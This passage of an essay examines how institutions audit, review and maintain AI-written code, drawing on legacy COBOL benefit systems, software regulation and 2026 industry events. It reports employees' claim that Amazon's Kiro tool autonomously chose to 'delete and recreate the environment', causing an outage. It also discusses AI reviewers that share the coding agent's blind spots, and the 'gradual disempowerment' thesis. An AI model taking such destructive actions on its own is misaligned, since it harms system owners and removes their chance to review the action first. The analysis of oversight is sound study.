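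The managers in that survey also thought AI-written code was better than their own developers' code when it was submitted, because it had a clean structure and few obvious bugs. Yet it reportedly caused almost twice as many critical problems in use as code that people had written and reviewed. The survey came from New Relic, which sells software for monitoring programs in use, so it had an interest in finding that problems appear late. The warning is still sensible, because people tend to take untidy code as a sign that something may be wrong, and an auditor who relies on that sign to choose what to examine will get little guidance from code that is always tidy.

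A missing reason is harder to deal with. If a coding agent decided for itself that a week with two days of work counts towards the limit, the auditor has no memo to look for. She can report that the program counts such weeks and that she found no authority for it, but only if she first discovers that it counts them.

She could ask an AI system to explain the code, and it would almost certainly produce an explanation. Even if it describes accurately what the code does, its account of the reasons may be a guess. If it has only the code to work from, it will probably connect the number 26 with a statute, since many American states have had a 26-week limit, and this may well be correct. But it may give an equally confident, wrong explanation for a strange rule that someone added to get around a fault.

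The greater danger is that the agency files this explanation as the program's specification. An auditor who later compares the program with the document will find that they agree even where the code is wrong, because the document was generated from the code. A generated description is still useful to someone navigating the code, as long as its date and origin are clear and she doesn't treat it as a statement of what the program should do.

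AI-written code can come with much better records than most COBOL had. An agency can keep the original request, the agent's questions and the answers it received, every version of the code, all test results, and the name of whoever approved the change. Programmers in 1975 rarely had time to record this much, but an agent can do it with almost no extra work. Some companies in New Relic's survey also have the AI system add logging to the programs it writes, so the programs record what they do in use. With a good log, an auditor could see which rule a program applied when it refused a particular claimant.

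These records are worth most if the system makes them during the work and nobody can alter them afterwards. A request from a named official, dated before the code, is evidence of what the agency wanted. A document that an agent writes after finishing the program is weaker evidence, because it may only describe the result. The agency also has to keep the records searchable for as long as it uses the program, which could be 40 years. Ten million pages of agent logs might help an auditor answer a question about one payment, but she could not read them all to find out what questions to ask.

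An institution that uses AI carefully should have a better history of changes than the owner of an old COBOL system, and may have better traceability. It will have a good statement of what the program should do only if people have made those decisions and written them down. It could easily have fewer people who can answer questions about the program. Bosch and his colleagues treat traceability and comprehensibility as a single dimension of trust in AI-assisted work, but an auditor needs to assess them separately, because a change may have a perfect paper trail from request to approval even though nobody involved understood it.

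### AI review of AI-written code

People can't read all the code that AI agents write, so companies increasingly have other AI systems review it. This is reasonable because an AI reviewer doesn't lose focus late in the week, and it can compare a change with thousands of files that a human reviewer would never open. But an auditor can rely on the review less if the reviewer tends to miss the same errors that the coding agent makes.

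Suppose 100 changes each contain a serious error, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors, whatever their kind. It misses 20. A second, equally good reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first's would leave only 4.

Now suppose that 50 of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the author and both reviewers share, perhaps about what counts as a week of work. The first reviewer misses all 50 of these and 10 of the others, so 60 errors remain. The second reviewer catches only 8 more, leaving 52. The agency would have two approvals for every change, but more than half of the errors would still be in service. These numbers are invented, not an estimate for real AI systems, but they show why a long list of approvals may mean little if the reviewers are alike.

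Programmers working separately can make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of the same program separately, then ran a million tests on each. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Two copies of one AI model have had exactly the same training, so it would be surprising if they were more independent than 27 people with different habits and teachers. Models from different companies may differ more, though they have probably learned from much of the same public code.

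An institution can make the review more independent by withholding the author's explanation from the reviewing system, which may otherwise accept the author's reading of the rule. Given only the statute, the system could work out what a set of invented claimants should receive and compare its answers with the program's. It might still misread the law in the same way as the author, so a lawyer should check the difficult cases.

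The auditor can also test the reviewer by planting perhaps 50 known errors among the changes, much as Oertel and his colleagues did in their participants' programs, and counting how many the reviewer catches. The errors should include misreadings of the agency's own rules as well as ordinary programming slips. The result would be better evidence of how well the reviewer works than the number of changes the reviewer has approved, though only for errors like the ones she planted.

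### Rules for banks, medical devices and aircraft

Regulators in some fields already require much of what an auditor needs, and their general software rules apply whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems. The detailed rules under the Act also require source code reviews and independence between the people who approve a change and those who request and carry it out.

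A bank could probably satisfy much of this while its staff understood very little of the code. The rules require a controlled process with evidence at each step, and AI agents are good at producing evidence. The independence requirement is harder to meet. If a developer's agent writes a change and a second agent built on the same model approves it, the bank may have separated the two functions on its organisation chart without getting a second opinion. The rules are about functions and don't settle how different two AI systems have to be.

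The US Food and Drug Administration's 2002 guidance on software validation for medical devices recommends tracing code back to the design and the risk analysis, and tracing tests back to both. It describes independent evaluation as preferable because people find it very hard to validate their own work. It also notes that exhaustive testing is possible only for the simplest programs. Manufacturers may use another method if it meets the law, but the guidance covers most of what the auditor of the benefits program was looking for.

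Aviation has the strictest rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts an industry standard, DO-178C, as a way to show that software on board an aircraft is safe enough. Its requirements get stricter as the possible consequences of a failure get worse. For the most critical software, developers must trace requirements to code and code to requirements, and show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. A decision with 40 conditions may need as few as 41 tests to show this, compared with 1.1 trillion to test every combination. The tests must come from the requirements, so if they never reach some part of the code, the developers have to explain why it is there. This would probably expose the programmer's 1991 rule about people who move house.

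The same standard has a sensible rule for tools that also suits AI, though it was written in 2011 without coding agents in mind. If developers carry out all the usual checks on code written by an AI system, they don't have to prove that the system is reliable. If they want to use its code without those checks, or let it replace one of them, they have to qualify the system, which means stating what it must do and showing that it does so. That would be very difficult for a general-purpose AI model.

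All this work is expensive, and aircraft makers do it because a failure could kill hundreds of people. The standard covers only software on board. It would not have applied to the crew-scheduling system that failed at Comair. It also doesn't apply to the crew-planning software that one company in Bosch and colleagues' study makes for airlines. AI now writes 22% of that company's production code.

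## How institutions lose control over rules held in software

An auditor who finds a wrong rule in a program can only report it, and someone else has to change the code. An institution's ability to change its code can disappear in stages. A programmer writes a rule into software, and staff come to follow the software instead of the statute. Changes become slow and risky, lawmakers choose policies that existing systems can carry out, and officials may eventually stop asking for anything else. The evidence is good for the earlier stages and weaker for the later ones.

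### How a rule changes when someone codes it

The law professor Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), describes how benefit rules changed when American states automated them. Between September 2004 and April 2007, Colorado's programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, which made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another took food stamps away from people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. The system also gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify.

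Citron argues that programmers who alter a rule in this way are making policy. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and let the public comment on it. Nobody did this for Colorado's 900 rules, and the programmers probably didn't know they had made any. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a later study of such systems, attributes their wrong rules more often to mistakes or inattention than to intent.

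Colorado's system was new in 2004, so age and retirements don't explain its errors. Citron relied heavily on the state's own release notes, which list corrections to the rules. The 900 errors are therefore mostly ones that somebody noticed, and there may have been others.

### When staff follow the code

In 2005, Florida's online benefits application made people choose their status from a menu that had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law entitled such relatives to benefits, but the online form was the only way to apply, and the state's eligibility workers could not overrule it. Whoever left the option out had in effect repealed part of the law, until the state settled a lawsuit and agreed to add the option.

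Colorado's caseworkers typed in fictitious data to get past errors in their system because programmers took a long time to correct some of the wrong rules. The workers still knew what the law required, but they could follow it only by giving the computer false facts. This also damaged the records, because anyone who later reviewed those payments would have been checking them against invented circumstances.

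Claimants can appeal, but Citron expects hearing officers to trust the computer, much as British judges trusted Horizon. A claimant may need an expert to read the code to prove that it contains a wrong rule. American courts decide whether to require such steps by weighing their cost against the interest at stake and the likely gain in accuracy, a test from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

If the expert costs $40,000 and the claimant stands to lose $3,000, a court that looked only at this case would probably refuse the expense. But if the same rule wrongly affects 5,000 people who each stand to lose that amount, the expert's work protects $15 million in benefits at a cost of $8 a person. Citron argues that a court that considers one claimant at a time will undervalue a correction to software, because applying it to the next case costs almost nothing.

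A state can know that its system works badly and still keep using it for years. In Colorado, a county worker might have to go through 80 screens to process one moderately complex application, copying data between them by hand, according to a case study by the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). The state repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food aid. The system kept processing applications, which made it easier for the state to put off replacing it.

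### The flat $600

When Congress expanded unemployment insurance in March 2020, it considered basing the extra payments on people's former earnings but instead added $600 a week to every claimant's benefit. The table compares how the two options would affect two people in an imaginary state that pays half of a worker's former wage, up to $450 a week.

| Weekly payment | Cashier who earned $500 | Engineer who earned $2,000 |
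|---|---|---|
| State benefit alone | $250 | $450 |
| With a flat $600 added | $850 | $1,050 |
| With $600 added, but no more than the former wage | $500 | $1,050 |
| Full replacement of the former wage | $500 | $2,000 |
| 70% of the former wage | $350 | $1,400 |

A program only has to add $600 to pay the flat sum. It needs the claimant's former wage to calculate any other supplement in the table, and it can't always work that out from the state benefit. Someone who receives the maximum of $450 may have earned $900 or $2,000.

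The Senate Finance Committee's *Unemployment Insurance During COVID-19* (2021), the record of a hearing on June 9, 2020, contains the reason for the flat sum. Senator Ron Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, said his party had wanted to replace lost wages in full. By his account, Labor Secretary Eugene Scalia insisted for days that this was impossible because states ran their programs on "Bronze Age technology" that couldn't do the calculation for individual workers. The Democrats then proposed $600 for everyone.

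Scalia confirmed part of this, telling the committee that some state systems were as much as 40 years old and that he had warned senators about the systems' age while they were writing the law. He had urged them to pay people by some other means. When Wyden asked whether states could now replace each worker's wage, Scalia said they had "made some progress" and would not say it was still impossible.

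Wyden was defending the $600 against the charge that it paid people too much, so he had a reason to blame the computers. But Republicans, who disliked the flat sum, gave the same explanation. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020) notes that 47 Republican senators voted to cap benefits at a person's former earnings, and that states said they would need six to eight months to set up their systems for this. The supplement was due to end on July 31, four months after the law passed, so if the states were right, it would have expired before they could apply the cap.

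The Labor Department told Congress in a memo that paying different people different amounts would be "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible" for states, according to an NPR report carried in GBH's *State Unemployment Agencies Could Take Months to Adapt to WH Proposal* (2020). The department dated the memo to mid-May, so it can't have influenced the vote in March. The department also cited the trouble states would have getting wage information, a reason unrelated to old software.

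### Whether the states really could not do it

State computers could already calculate a share of someone's wages. Whittaker and Isaacs (2021) explain in *Current Status of Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits*, written for the Congressional Research Service, that most states set the ordinary benefit at half of the claimant's average weekly wage, up to a maximum. Wyden's phrase about technology that can't do the sums is therefore wrong if taken literally. The difficulty was changing the calculation quickly and safely while the programs were paying millions of people.

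The same law also created a new benefit for self-employed people, whom the ordinary system generally excludes. No state had ever run such a program statewide, yet Sanders (2020), in *Statement of Scott B. Sanders Before the Committee on Finance*, testified for the association of state workforce agencies that every state was paying the benefit by the end of May, two months after the law passed. The estimate of six to eight months for a cap may still be reasonable, because a cap has to connect with the existing calculation, whereas a state can build a new program beside its old code. It may be easier to add a whole benefit to an old system than to make a small change to an existing one.

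Even a flat sum had been hard to implement in 2009, when Congress added $25 a week to unemployment benefits and many states had to set up separate payment systems to handle it, according to The Express Tribune. The newspaper expected states to have saved the code, which they could reuse for the $600 payment in 2020. If they did, the earlier work made a flat payment easier to implement in 2020 but did not make the alternatives any easier.

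Congress also needed a rule that would work everywhere. Whittaker and Isaacs count 53 separate unemployment programs, including those of the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. If each independently had a 95% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all would be ready would be 0.95⁵³, or about 7%. A national policy can therefore be impractical even when almost any single state could carry it out.

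The flat sum had other reasons besides old software. People needed money within weeks, and the first states began paying the $600 on April 4. The average state benefit was $378 a week in late 2019, so adding $600 brought it to $978, about what the average worker earned. There was also a precedent from 2009. According to PBS's *More states begin to pay additional $600 in unemployment aid*, Michele Evermore, an analyst at the National Employment Law Project, saw the money mainly as a public health measure that let people stay at home. This is a good argument for a generous payment, but it doesn't explain why everyone should get the same amount.

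University of Chicago researchers estimated that, as a result, 68% of eligible unemployed workers would receive more in benefits than they had earned at work, and that the median worker would receive 134% of their former wage. In this case the software's limits left most recipients better off, at the expense of taxpayers and perhaps of employers who were trying to hire.

None of these statements includes the claim that nobody understood the code. Sanders blamed money and staffing, and said that the formula for funding state administration had hardly changed since the mid-1980s. States were also dealing with the surge in claims. More programmers and an earlier start might have been enough to change the software. The $600 figure is strong evidence that lawmakers fit policy to software, but it only weakly supports the idea that they had to because people no longer understood it.

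### Requests that nobody makes

Lawmakers kept asking for wage-based payments. In July 2020 the White House proposed replacing about 70% of lost pay, and the state agencies' association told Congress that most states would need 8 to 20 weeks to make the change. That was shorter than the six to eight months states had reportedly estimated for a cap. The states may have learned from the spring, or the two estimates may have covered different work.

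The Republicans' bill would have allowed for some delay by paying a flat $200 in August and September before requiring states to switch to 70% of lost wages from October, according to the *Summary of UI Provisions in the HEALS Act* (2020). It didn't become law. Congress later restored the supplement as a flat $300 for weeks starting on or after December 27, and in March 2021 extended it until September.

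If states had started work on a cap in March, they could have finished it by December 27, nine months after the first law, even by their own longest estimate. But Congress had never required them to start. When each decision covers only the next few months, a technical limit can last much longer than it would take to remove, because the work always takes too long to help in the current emergency. Politics may explain the second flat sum just as well, since the parties still disagreed about how generous it should be.

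There is less evidence that officials give up on a policy before proposing it in public. Citron expects agencies to prefer rules based on simple, easily coded questions over rules that require a person's judgement. She cites Rochelle Hahn, who worked on a legal aid website in Massachusetts and said that technology specialists there had talked officians out of benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. Hahn describes officials giving up on policies in this way, but her account is one person's remark on a podcast.

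Better evidence would be hard to find, because proposals dropped in a meeting with the IT department seldom leave a public record. The specialists may also be right. If a more exact rule would help 200 people and cost $5 million to code, an agency could do more good by spending the money on caseworkers. Officials lose control only if they no longer know they are making this choice, or if the cost is so high that their preferences hardly matter.

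### Weizenbaum on programs nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, foresaw much of this in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He observed that teams built large systems over many years, and that most of the original programmers had left by the time a system came into use. By then, no single person or small team could understand how it worked. COBOL was only 16 years old at the time he was writing, so he didn't think such ignorance took decades to develop.

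Weizenbaum concluded that institutions would make decisions by criteria nobody could state, because the criteria existed only in the program. The program's rules would also become "immune to change", since anyone who altered it substantially without understanding it was likely to break it, perhaps beyond repair, so programmers could only add to it. As the system grew and people relied on it more, they would come to treat whatever it contained as legitimate knowledge.

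An institution can lose the ability to overrule its computer. An official who disagrees with a result can't point to the faulty step if she doesn't know what the steps are, and she can't switch the system off if other work has come to depend on it. Weizenbaum thought that introducing a computer into a complex activity could be an irreversible commitment, even if nobody saw it that way at the time.

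Old government systems support a weaker version of this claim. The IRS keeps changing its Master File, though not easily or cheaply, and Colorado corrected hundreds of rules within three years, so the rules could be changed. Weizenbaum's remark that such systems can only grow describes the Master File fairly well.

His evidence consists mostly of anecdotes. In one, Pentagon computers turned reports of secret bombing raids on Cambodia into false reports of raids on Vietnam, and government leaders received these. The people who arranged the deception knew exactly what the program did, so the story illustrates misplaced trust in computer output but is weak evidence about programs that nobody understands.

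Weizenbaum also suggested that neighbourhoods might have run welfare services through people using their own judgement if computers hadn't allowed governments to automate the existing centralised system. We can't test this, and local officials have often judged claimants unfairly. But a government whose computers apply the present rules efficiently has less reason to ask whether it should have different ones, and counting coding errors wouldn't reveal this problem.

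### The argument about gradual disempowerment

Weizenbaum worried about institutions that could not change their programs. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about institutions that may no longer have much reason to serve people. Their argument doesn't require any AI system to seize power or disobey its owner. It goes roughly like this:

1. Governments and companies have served people partly because people vote, sue and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions couldn't function without human work and cooperation.
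2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for much of that work. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, and competitors put pressure on those who hold back.
3. People then have less to withhold. A government that no longer needs many officials, soldiers or wage-earning taxpayers loses some of its practical reasons to listen to them.
4. Votes and laws weaken too, because they had relied partly on that dependence. Influence lost in one area makes it harder to defend the others. If companies need fewer workers, for example, their owners may have more influence over the laws that protect workers.

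The Colorado caseworkers who typed in fictitious data had, on a small scale, the kind of influence that Kulveit and his colleagues have in mind. They held no political office, but the state needed them to operate the system, and they used that position to work around its errors. An AI agent in the same job might apply the wrong rule to every claimant. It might also notice the conflict with the law and report it, if the agency had designed it to do so, but the correction would then depend on the agency's choice, whereas the agency could not choose whether its human caseworkers had consciences.

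The experience with COBOL supports one part of this argument, that rules become hard to change once an institution depends on the software that contains them. People could lose practical control of a rule this way even if everyone in the institution still meant well.

The legacy-code precedent doesn't show that institutions turn away from human interests. The agencies that own COBOL systems still employ people, collect taxes from workers and answer to elected politicians, so the cause that Kulveit and his colleagues describe has been mostly absent. In 2020, Congress responded to the limits of old software by paying most unemployment claimants more than they had earned, which doesn't suggest indifference to them. Colorado's system treated many people badly, but lawsuits and public anger forced the state to spend heavily on finding and correcting the errors.

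Automation has already replaced some human work in these agencies. Florida cut the workforce of its Department of Children and Family Services by 43% after automating benefits, according to figures Citron cites. This is the state whose menu excluded relatives caring for children. Bad design explains that menu just as well as early disempowerment does, and a lawsuit was enough to fix it.

### Objections to the thesis

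People who do no paid work can still have a great deal of political influence. Governments don't need pensioners' labour, for example, but spend enormous sums on them. Britain underpaid some of its pensioners for decades but began to repay them once the errors became public. This suggests that votes and legal rights can protect people whose work nobody needs. Kulveit and his colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers, who include their children and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has seen how well such rights would protect people if most people's work weren't needed.

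When the paper appeared, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that this kind of failure seems unlikely if AI systems reliably do what their users intend and cost little extra to build that way. People could ask such systems to warn them if they were losing influence and to help them defend it. A claimant in Colorado, for instance, could have had an AI system compare the refusal of her claim with the statute and write her appeal.

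This would have left the claimant better off than she was in 2005. But the agency would have AI systems too, and those would be faithful to the agency. Whether she won might still depend on whether she could see the code and whether a court would listen to her. Greenblatt's objection gives us more reason to expect that people will notice a loss of influence than that they can reverse it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise that AI will leave people with little to do. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems. If so, institutions would still depend on people, who could refuse to cooperate. Much would then depend on how closely people supervise these systems. At the company that He and his colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as output grew.

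### If rules became cheap to change

The most practical objection is that AI could reverse the process that made coded rules so rigid. If an agent can find every place where a program uses the 26-week limit, change them all and write the tests in an afternoon, an agency's rules might be easier to change than at any time since a programmer first coded them. Lawmakers could choose the policy they wanted and have the software changed to match.

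How much time AI could save depends on how long each part of the work takes. Suppose that a state needs 16 weeks to start paying a share of former wages: 6 for programming, 6 for testing, and 4 for obtaining wage records and settling legal questions. A state that began on March 27, 2020 would have finished on July 17, two weeks before the supplement ended. If AI made the programming ten times as fast, the work would take 0.6 + 6 + 4 = 10.6 weeks, and the state would have finished around June 9. If AI also halved the testing time, the work would take 7.6 weeks. These figures are invented, but savings of that size could have made a different policy worth attempting, although faster programming and testing would not have provided wage records that the state didn't have.

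Testing is the hardest part of a software change to shorten safely. A state that doesn't understand its program has to test much more widely or accept a greater risk, even if an agent writes the change in an hour.

Cheap changes could also create new problems of control. Each time someone translates a law into code, they may alter it by mistake, so an agency that rewrites its rules every month needs to check them every month. Lawmakers may add exceptions they would once have rejected as too expensive, until claimants can no longer tell what they are entitled to. The slowness of an old system also sometimes protects people. If an official needs only an afternoon to change who qualifies for a benefit, the people affected may find out only when their payments stop.

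Some agencies may use software whose rules nobody wrote. Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that a state agency claimed its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog of claims in a month. If such a system learns from statutes, officials can compare its decisions with the text, but a system that learns from past decisions will probably learn their mistakes too. A system that had learned from Colorado's decisions in 2005 might have kept refusing Medicaid to cancer patients after the state corrected the original code, and officials would have had no line of code to change to stop it.

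## Dependence on whoever can still maintain the code

To correct a wrong rule, the owner of a COBOL system usually turned to a long-serving employee, a retiree who agreed to come back, or a vendor with its own specialists. An institution whose code comes from AI agents relies on a model, the company that supplies it, and the few employees who can direct the model and judge the result.

### Old maintainers and new ones

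| | Long-serving staff and returning retirees | Outside vendors | AI model and its supplier | Staff who direct the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Few people, and a new one needs years of training | As long as the vendor keeps its specialists | At any hour and in large numbers, until someone cuts off access | Few, if the institution has stopped training them |
| Price | Salaries or fees | Whatever the contract says, and hard to refuse later | Low for each task, but the supplier sets it | Salaries |
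| Knowledge of the system | Often deep, including reasons nobody wrote down | Best if the vendor built the system | Whatever the code and records contain | Depends on how much of the code they study |
| Accountability | The employer can question them | A contract covers failures | The supplier answers for the model, seldom for the customer's program | They answer for code they may not understand |
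| On departure | Unwritten knowledge goes with them | Another vendor has to learn the system | Another model can read the code but may behave differently | Nobody is left to judge the AI's work |

The AI model is far more readily available than a human maintainer and usually cheaper. The IRS needed four to five years to train a developer for its Master File. In July 2026 Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that its Claude Fable 5 model read and $50 for every million it wrote, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). A program of 200,000 lines, at perhaps ten tokens a line, would cost about $20 to read once. Reading all of it 50 times during a difficult repair would cost about $1,000.

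Veteran maintainers have an advantage because they know things about the code that nobody wrote down. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* said he sometimes has to ask a colleague why she wrote the code a certain way, but "the model has no way to ask." Some teams therefore set their agents to stop and consult a person when information is missing. In the study's survey, 83.5% of respondents rated this approach effective, but it works only while somebody still knows the answer.

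Accountability is weaker when an AI model writes the software than when a traditional vendor does. Fujitsu employed people who knew the Horizon program, so a court could in principle have questioned them about it. Nobody at an AI company is likely to know a benefits program that one of its models wrote for a customer. The company can explain its service, but the agency has to answer questions about the program's 26-week limit.

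### Repairs that only AI can make

Suppose a claimant complains that the program paid her for 25 weeks when she was due 26. An agent wrote the code that counts the weeks, and nobody on the staff understands it. A developer passes the complaint to the agent, which finds a likely cause, changes 60 lines and runs the tests. They pass and the agency pays the claimant, but nobody has read the 60 new lines. When the next fault appears, the developer has less reason to investigate it herself and would need longer to do so.

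This loop can reduce what people know even if no one resigns. Suppose an office's staff understand 40,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. If agents rewrite a tenth of the code each year, spread evenly across the system, and nobody studies the changes, the staff will understand about 23,600 lines after five years and 13,900 after ten. Real repairs cluster in the parts that break most often, so the staff may stop understanding those parts first.

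Some developers already use AI to maintain code that people can't understand. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* reports interviews, held between February and May 2026, with 20 people at 12 organisations who built AI agents for software work. One described giving a bug to an AI system because people couldn't understand the code, then running the existing tests on its fix. A follow-up survey asked 80 people who had built such agents to rate 12 practices on a five-point scale, from very ineffective to essential. Returning maintenance to AI came last, with 53.9% rating it effective.

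The 53.9% figure is a share of opinions, not of faults that agents repaired. It fits 41 people out of 76, if four of the 80 respondents answered "I don't know". Even in a random sample, which this wasn't, the margin of error with so few respondents would be about 11 percentage points either way, so it is unclear whether a majority of agent builders think the practice works. Agent builders have a professional interest in AI maintenance, which makes its last place a little more telling. The researchers conclude that AI maintenance "bypassed rather than repaid" comprehension debt and made teams more dependent on AI.

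### Whether agents can keep a program in repair

An institution might accept this dependence if agents could keep fixing whatever broke, but tests of single repairs can't show whether they can. SWE-bench, for example, gives an agent a reported fault from a real software project and checks the fix with tests written by people. Each task starts from a fresh copy of a project, so the agent's earlier patches never interfere with later ones.

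A test of maintenance has to run much longer on the same program. Suppose an agent's changes each have a 1% chance of causing damage that the tests miss. The agent would look excellent on any single repair, but its chance of making 50 changes without hidden damage is 0.99⁵⁰, about 61%, and its chance of making 200 is about 13%. At a 0.1% risk per change, the chance for 200 changes is about 82%. Human maintainers make hidden mistakes too, so a fair test would give people and agents the same long series of changes.

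Some developers described warning signs in the interviews. One said that agents tend to add conditions and small helper programs to existing code rather than reorganise it, even when they wrote that code themselves. Another found the same thousand lines in two places and a function that nothing used. Naur's compiler deteriorated in much the same way after its original authors stopped advising on it. The interview accounts are anecdotes, and the developers who gave them mostly said that AI had made their work faster.

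It can also be hard to tell a real decline in scores from chance. An interviewee reported that the same model with the same settings could score differently on two runs.

The better-controlled evidence on work in large, mature projects is old. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers worked on code they already knew, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rohde (2026) points out in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and complained that it missed requirements for compatibility with older versions. The trial didn't follow a codebase through a long series of AI repairs. Agents have also improved a great deal since, so the 44% figure is a poor guide to how a model from late 2026 would perform. The problem of missed requirements may last longer, because even a stronger model can't read a requirement that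 exists only in someone's memory.

### Skills left over from manual work

If an agent fails, people can take over only if they have kept the necessary skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Companies had former manual operators monitor the new equipment, and these operators could recognise and deal with trouble because they knew from experience how the process behaved. Later operators would not have that experience, so the first generation of automation was "riding" on skills that people no longer had a reason to learn.

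A bank that adopts coding agents in 2026 is at that first stage. Its senior developers learned by writing and repairing programs themselves, so its early results may be better than those it gets after they retire.

Ginac thinks coding agents also remove a safeguard that Bainbridge's plants still had. In those plants, skilled operators overlapped with their successors for some years, so a company could arrange training before the veterans left. With coding agents, veterans stop working out changes themselves at the same time as newcomers do, so a veteran who reviews a newcomer's work may be out of date too. Ginac doesn't think sending veterans more AI-written changes to review would solve this, because people learn less from checking a change than from working it out, and a longer queue leaves less attention for each one.

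Only half of this claim has direct support. Shen and Tamkin's experiment showed that people learned less about an unfamiliar library when AI helped them. For the veterans, Ginac cites METR's finding that experienced developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, but that finding doesn't show how well they knew their systems. He also leaves open whether the two losses make each other worse.

The interviews with agent builders also include a developer with over 16 years of experience who had written no code by hand for six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. Some veterans have evidently stopped writing code by hand, though this one may still have a very good understanding of the code.

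Hiring decisions could shorten the overlap further. Rohde argues that managers see plausible AI output, conclude that AI has replaced the skill needed to produce it, and hire fewer beginners. They discover the mistake only when something unusual breaks and the institution has too few experienced people to deal with it. This argument is theoretical and not based on new data, but the IRS did something similar when budget cuts, rather than AI, stopped it from training its own staff.

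### Amazon's coding tool and its outages

Amazon's recent outages look at first as if the company lost control of its systems by depending on AI tools. In November 2025, two senior executives told staff that Amazon now recommended Kiro, its own AI coding tool. According to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025), the company would keep supporting tools already in use but didn't plan to support additional third-party ones. Kiro relied largely on technology from Anthropic, so the policy gave Amazon more control over the product its engineers used than over the model behind it.

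In December an Amazon cloud service failed. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* relays a Financial Times report in which unnamed employees blamed the AI tool Kiro. They said Kiro had been working on a problem autonomously and chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage.

Amazon blamed "user error", namely misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption was brief, affected one tool for tracking cloud spending in one of its 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. It added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual work. Afterwards it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

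Both accounts could be partly true. Faulty access controls would explain how a tool could delete something important, but not whether Kiro deleted it. An employee with the same access could have done the same damage. But an institution that lets an agent carry out repairs has to give it some access to working systems, and the agent can then make a mistake before anyone reviews its plan.

The six-hour outage of March 5, 2026 was more serious. Customers couldn't check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 reported problems. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon at the time attributed the outage to "a software code deployment". Amazon's retail managers then met to discuss several recent failures. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note seen by the Financial Times mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" among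 other factors in a "trend of incidents". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of the incidents. It said an AI tool was involved in only one, in which an engineer followed advice the tool had taken from an outdated wiki. It also said that reports of new approval rules for AI-assisted work were false and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims. Amazon did not identify in its statement which outage involved the wiki.

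The public evidence can't settle all of this. The briefing note came from inside Amazon, but it was preliminary, and "AI-assisted" could include an engineer who only asked a tool for advice. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in defending it. Ginac presents these events as an example of poor governance and doesn't claim that generated code caused a failure.

Even by Amazon's account, the wiki incident illustrates a weakness of AI as a maintainer. An engineer who had worked on the system for years might have known that the page was out of date. The tool had access to the page, but apparently neither the tool nor the engineer involved had any information showing that it was outdated.

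Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, reports that Amazon had reversed the coding policy by May 2026 and was allowing its engineers to use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Tangermann, in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, attributes the reversal to growing demand from employees. A company as large as Amazon can evidently change its coding tools within about six months, while Pennsylvania spent over a decade trying to replace its unemployment system.

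### Interruptions of supply in 2026

A customer can also lose an AI maintainer because of someone else's decision. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

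The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back on July 1. Customers had gone 19 days without it, after almost no warning.

The order probably did little harm to anyone's code. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days, so few institutions could have come to depend on it, and those could switch to an older Claude model. A bank would find a similar order harder to cope with if the restricted model had maintained its programs for three years. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that such controls can also cover internal tools that automatically send code to a restricted model, and foreign employees who use it indirectly. A company might therefore have to find out which of its systems used the model before it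 could comply.

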